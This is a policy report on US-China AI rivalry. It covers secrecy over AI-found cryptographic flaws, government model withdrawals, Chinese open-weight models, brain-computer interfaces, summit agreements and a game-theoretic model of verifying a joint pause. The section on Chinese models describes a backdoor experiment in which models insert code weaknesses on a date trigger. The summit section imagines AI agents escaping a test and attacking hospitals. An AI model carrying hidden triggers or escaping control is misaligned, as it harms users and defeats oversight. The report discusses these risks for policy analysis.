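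Secrecy protects people here. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the weaknesses are in algorithms now in use. If the companies published their methods, attackers could use them long before every bank and hospital had changed its software. Others can still act on the statement because it identifies which newer standards to adopt. Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

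But two companies made these discoveries separately, so a third could do the same, perhaps in China. Secrecy may delay that for an unknown length of time, and the next discovery might go unnoticed. A spy agency that finds a weakness has a strong reason to keep it secret, and it can store encrypted messages now to read later. Foreign governments may suspect Washington of doing this, since it learned of the weaknesses first and runs large spying operations.

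Outside experts also can't check the companies' assurances in detail. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published different results, including a new attack on a family of problems used in quantum-resistant cryptography. A panel of cryptographers was able to examine that work and conclude that it didn't break the new US standards. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so publishing the attack did little harm and prevented a mistake.

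These cases suggest that developers should publish quickly when few people depend on the flawed system, and withhold details when many do, but only until the flaw is fixed. Independent experts with access to the secret findings could confirm that the danger is real and that a fix is under way. Britain's cybersecurity agency has done part of this by confirming that the discovery is new and valid, though it relied on a US government briefing.

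### The models that Washington withdrew

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

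The episode raises doubts about the claim that the United States can't risk slowing its own companies. An administration that held this view kept leading American models off the market for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. The delay probably reduced the lead by less than that, because a company can continue its research while a model is unavailable. The episode also showed that export controls, which Washington normally uses to hold China back, can quickly stop an American release.

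But the government did this without a public standard, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about how its testing framework worked, according to The Information. It may have good reasons to hide some tests, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, but it has much less reason to hide the rules for deciding whether a model may be sold. Companies that don't know these rules can't prepare the right safety evidence, and researchers can't learn whether the withdrawal removed a danger. A secret process can also favor companies with friends in government, or let officials call a commercial or political dispute a security risk.

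### Chinese models inside American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were building on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, good and easy to adapt. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs fear that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

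A downloaded Chinese model poses a different risk from a Chinese app, because a company can run the model on its own computers without sending data to China. The harder problem is that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior. A developer could hide a similar trigger in a model before releasing it.

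That experiment shows that a model can contain hidden triggers, but it isn't evidence that Chinese developers have planted any. American models could contain them too, which is one reason other governments worry about depending on those models. It is sensible to keep models that nobody can fully inspect out of power stations and weapons, wherever they come from. A general ban would do more harm, since outside researchers rely on Chinese open-weight models to study how advanced AI works. The chairs' narrower proposal would not affect that research.

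### Whether neural interfaces deserve the same urgency

Politicians often mention BCIs and AI together, and the Treasury's investment proposal treats them almost identically. It would ban investment in Chinese AI developers whatever their systems can do, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The two technologies are at very different stages:

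| | Neural interfaces | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest public evidence of military value | People steering simulated aircraft | Models breaking into a hardened test network and finding weaknesses in cryptography |
| Users | Dozens of people with long-term implants in trials, and buyers of headsets | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Money | $932 million for American start-ups in most of 2026 | $13 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI alone |
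| What it takes to add a user | An operation, or a headset, and usually individual calibration | An account or a download |

Implants can't spread nearly as fast as software. If 100 hospitals each operated on two patients a week, about 10,000 people would receive an implant in a year. A popular AI model can reach 10,000 computers within a day, and its developer can't get it back. China has removed one delay for implants, since hospitals there can start human studies after their own review and only need to notify the national health authority, according to Kovalev. But the hospitals still need surgeons and willing patients.

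Militaries therefore have less reason to hurry with neural interfaces than with AI. A government that rushed soldiers into surgery to gain the "speed of thought" would expose them to medical risks for a benefit nobody has demonstrated. If it kept the work secret, civilian doctors wouldn't learn about infections or failed electrodes that could also harm their patients.

Kosal and Putney still see a reason to act early, because countries that adopt BCIs late may have little say over the rules for using them, especially in war. But a country doesn't have to give its soldiers implants to propose such rules. It can require secure devices, limit what data employers and governments may collect, and insist that soldiers be free to refuse an implant. These steps are easier to take now than after companies and armies have built systems that depend on the data.

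Researchers could help settle how seriously to take the military claims by having trained operators control the same real drones with a BCI and with ordinary hand controls, while moving, tired and under pressure, and publishing the errors as well as the times. Surgery to implant a BCI might be worth the risk for a few specialists if it was clearly better. If hand controls did as well, neither country would lose much by letting the other adopt BCIs first.

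## Whether the two countries can slow down together

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow down. A joint slowdown would answer the main objection to restraint, which is that a country that slows down alone will fall behind. But each government would need good reason to believe the other was complying, and enough time to react if it wasn't.

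### What the summits produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Including AI in the trade negotiations gives the talks senior officials and regular meetings, but also ties them to a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027.

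The American negotiators proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. They did not discuss export controls in the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), though it used the term "artificial intelligence" instead.

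Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals, a quick call from Beijing might keep Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But Beijing would have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it. When Washington and Moscow made a similar promise about nuclear accidents in 1971, they specified which kinds of event required a warning.

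Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help both without revealing how either builds its models. The two governments set the next round for November 27, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

### Humans in military decisions

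Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

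China's account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. If a single approval is enough, software could choose hundreds of targets the same day without breaking the rule.

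In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower but clearer promise than the new principle. Neither government has explained how it would apply the new principle or check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent pour empêcher l'IA de prendre seule*. Checking would be difficult because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

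The principle could still be useful if officers on both sides train for it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody had set clear limits beforehand. He wants researchers to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or widen a war. Chinese and American officers could discuss such scenarios in their working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

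After returning from Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he gave no details or timetable.

### What American companies have promised

The White House Accord of September 29 covers American companies only. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of checks:

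1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

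None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It could still help a later agreement with China, because a company that already admits auditors and keeps training records would find international inspections easier to accept.

Sam Altman and Brockman went further on November 30, proposing that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

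Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and gives a single figure. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A model trained this way can get much better at programming or hacking without predicting ordinary text any better.

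Another difficulty for an agreement with China is that measuring perplexity wouldn't help inspectors find a model that its developer hides. To measure a model's perplexity, inspectors must be able to run it on text that its developer hasn't seen, which they can do if the developer has declared the model.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

Li Gan, the economist who modeled a race between AI companies, has also modeled how long a pause between rivals could last. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

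If the leader stopped alone, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes, so its progress slows. For catching up to take 12 months in the model, 81% of the follower's progress must at first come from learning from the leader.

A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows the effect. When the gap is 100 points, the follower gains about 13 points a month from the leader's work and 3 from its own. When the gap has shrunk to 50, it gains only about 7 a month from the leader's work and still 3 from its own. It closes the first half of the gap in about four months and the second half in about eight.

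This allows the United States a somewhat longer slowdown than Amodei's rule, which says a slowdown should not exceed the lead. By Gan's numbers, a country with a six-month lead could stop for a year, but it would then have no lead left.

### How growing computing power shortens a pause

A joint pause preserves the leader's advantage, but the follower could cheat by restarting in secret. The leader would then have to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A secret program that starts later would therefore have more chips and take less time to catch up.

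Gan assigns a value to each outcome for a country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring and an open race is worth 1. Cheating without a response from the rival is worth 3.2, while keeping the pause as the rival cheats is worth only 0.6. The rest follows from these numbers:

1. If a country cheats and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2.
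2. Honesty pays 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%.
3. If the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors must work harder to have the same 32% chance of discovering the program in time.
4. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country | Worth paying? |
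|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when a secret program would need about 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the two countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. The AI Futures Project, the source of several of Gan's inputs, has proposed a five-year pause.

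If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. Little more than four months of the planned three-year pause would then remain, and development would resume before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause couldn't begin. If the leader needed a month to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation would hold only until month 14.8. The countries could extend cooperation to month 25.5 by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting each other verify it, because restraint would then be safer and worth more to both.

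Rivals have less time to reach an agreement when they are closer together. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement could start. Gan also found that if the leader could expect to win 55% of control in an open race, rather than 50%, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to 10.8, because the follower would have less to gain from restraint and more reason to cheat. Measures that hold China back could therefore help an agreement by lengthening the American lead, but harm it by reducing the share of control China could expect to win in a race.

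### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Almost all of these numbers are assumptions. The six-month gap is close to published estimates of how far China is behind the American frontier, but the 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American work. Gan chose the values of the four outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

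Small changes to these choices can undo the result. In the main example, the governments believe a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the underlying scenario's figure of 80%, an agreement becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that a government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk, restraint is worth less and the agreement fails almost at once.

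Gan also assumes that a side that cheats gains something important simply by passing the paused leader. In the model, the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. So passing the leader matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Chips that accumulate during a pause make it easier to break out. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Negotiators could therefore make a pause last longer by restricting new data centers as well as research.

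### When limits at home make the world less safe

Some rules that make American AI safer could make the world less safe while China keeps racing. Gan compared several such rules, and the results depend heavily on what is assumed to happen after one country finishes developing the most advanced AI. In the main version, the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both programs, perhaps by using its AI for defense. In the other, each country's program remains dangerous until that country finishes.

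| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if both programs run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk from its own AI reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lets its researchers use only models from some months earlier | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 5% of its computing power into research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
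| Stops for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

On its own, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up and runs equally dangerous models with less safety research. A steady limit on research works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

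This is a reason to be wary of rules under which companies slow down only once their models look dangerous, as in many company safety policies. But in the last column, the ceiling is no longer harmful and has no effect, while the other measures all help at least a little. The case for a long joint pause depends on the same assumption, that the first country to finish ends the danger. Two years of mutual restraint would leave a 7% risk if that is true and 79% if it isn't. An agreement therefore has to cover safety after the pause, when both countries start building again.

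### Counting chips and auditing data centers

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they can't tell from outside the building how capable a model is. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system based on chip counts, in which governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. People could keep using existing models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

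The plan to count advanced chips is feasible for now because a few factories make nearly all of them, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave few records. Counting them would also be awkward for Beijing, which would have to show Washington chips that American law had barred it from buying. American negotiators might need to promise not to use the count to tighten export controls. Each country would also hesitate to let the other's inspectors into its military data centers.

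Inspectors at a declared data center would have to distinguish training a new model from using an existing one, preferably without seeing company secrets. If the two governments didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let each other check that they stayed off, but they would then lose the benefits of the AI they already had.

Cheaters could also split a large training run among many small sites. A slower problem is that training methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of what it was the year before. Suppose that a dangerous model now needs 10,000 chips. At the slow rate it would need about 120 after four years, and at the fast rate it would need about three after two years. A limit that works when the countries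 sign the agreement could soon be far too high.

Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a finished model can run on a few, and no government can prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Checking what researchers do

An agreement would also have to restrict research, which would otherwise keep making training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from the same institute, lists 28 ways to check compliance. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI programs could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect its trade secrets. Governments could interview researchers and offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for them and their families.

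The main weakness of an agreement to slow down is that small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end Nvidia chips to develop, and knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger and more visible data center.

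The small number of experts also helps inspectors. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and their colleagues might notice if many of the best disappeared into a secret program. This advantage shrinks as AI takes over more of the research, because a government can copy an AI that does research and hide it on a few machines.

Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's model leaves this risk out. In the model, inspections needn't be perfect, since a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. But at that rate, a government that cheated anyway would escape discovery about two times in three, so the inspections would be poor protection against a disaster.

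### Beijing's position

China has called for both cooperation and continued development. In May, its foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote AI and improve its governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry welcomed further talks, and Xi has called for AI to stay under human control. These statements suggest that Beijing is open to cooperation on safety.

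But Beijing understandably distrusts the American calls for pacing, because a joint pause would leave it about six months behind and Washington is still restricting China's access to chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

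Beijing also has its own interest in separating safety from chip controls. It can support human control in general terms while continuing to catch up, and it has published no proposal for inspecting Chinese laboratories. A fair test of both governments would be an offer that requires a concession from each. For example, China could admit inspectors to its largest data centers, and the United States could agree not to tighten chip controls while inspections were under way. Neither side has publicly made such an offer.

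### The case against an agreement

Opponents of a pause can accept that a race is dangerous and still think a pause would be worse. If one country cheated, it would gain a lead and might use it before anyone could respond. American companies face courts, journalists and employees who can speak publicly, so an opponent might expect a program to be easier to hide in China. Chinese officials could answer that the US military also keeps secrets, but secrecy on both sides makes it harder for each country to check that the other has paused.

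A pause would also delay the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. Gan's example largely leaves these out. It counts a pause as saving money because the countries spend less on development, and this saving accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 gained from restraint. If the lost benefits canceled the saving, restraint would be worth only 0.9 more than racing. By Gan's formula, the inspectors would then need a window of about 27 months instead of 6.9. Only 12 months are available, so no agreement could start. Even at half the monitoring cost, they would need 13 months. A slowdown that let people keep using and improving existing products would be easier to justify than a complete halt.

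VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An agreement between two governments wouldn't need a global regulator, and he has now promised guardrails with Xi. But he has also rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which seems to rule out a pause. Bessent, who leads the talks, told an interviewer that the promise about military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

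Congress may matter more from January, since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks the result has left Trump less able to deliver what he promises Xi, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The result might also push him toward stricter limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind only American companies, though, so the US would again face the problem of a rival that keeps racing.

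### Rules for brain-computer interfaces

International rules for brain-computer interfaces already exist on paper. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect people's neural data and mental privacy. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except as treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity.

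Governments are expected to consider a UNESCO recommendation and report on what they have done, but it isn't a treaty, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. Companies have no direct duties under it. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, after which it won't even have to report.

China's 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research are national and more specific. Under them, researchers should obtain informed consent, protect participants' data and submit their work for ethical review. The guidelines carry no penalties of their own, so a patient's protection depends on hospital ethics boards, device regulators and China's general laws on privacy and medicine. They don't apply to American researchers or let American inspectors check Chinese researchers.

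The two countries could cooperate on implants without slowing anyone down. If both required makers to report every infection, failure and removal to a shared database, surgeons in Shanghai and Michigan could learn from each other's patients. This rule would also be easier to check than a limit on AI research, because implants require operations, and hospitals keep records of those. Secret military trials would be the exception, and neither UNESCO's recommendation nor China's guidelines would let one country inspect the other's.
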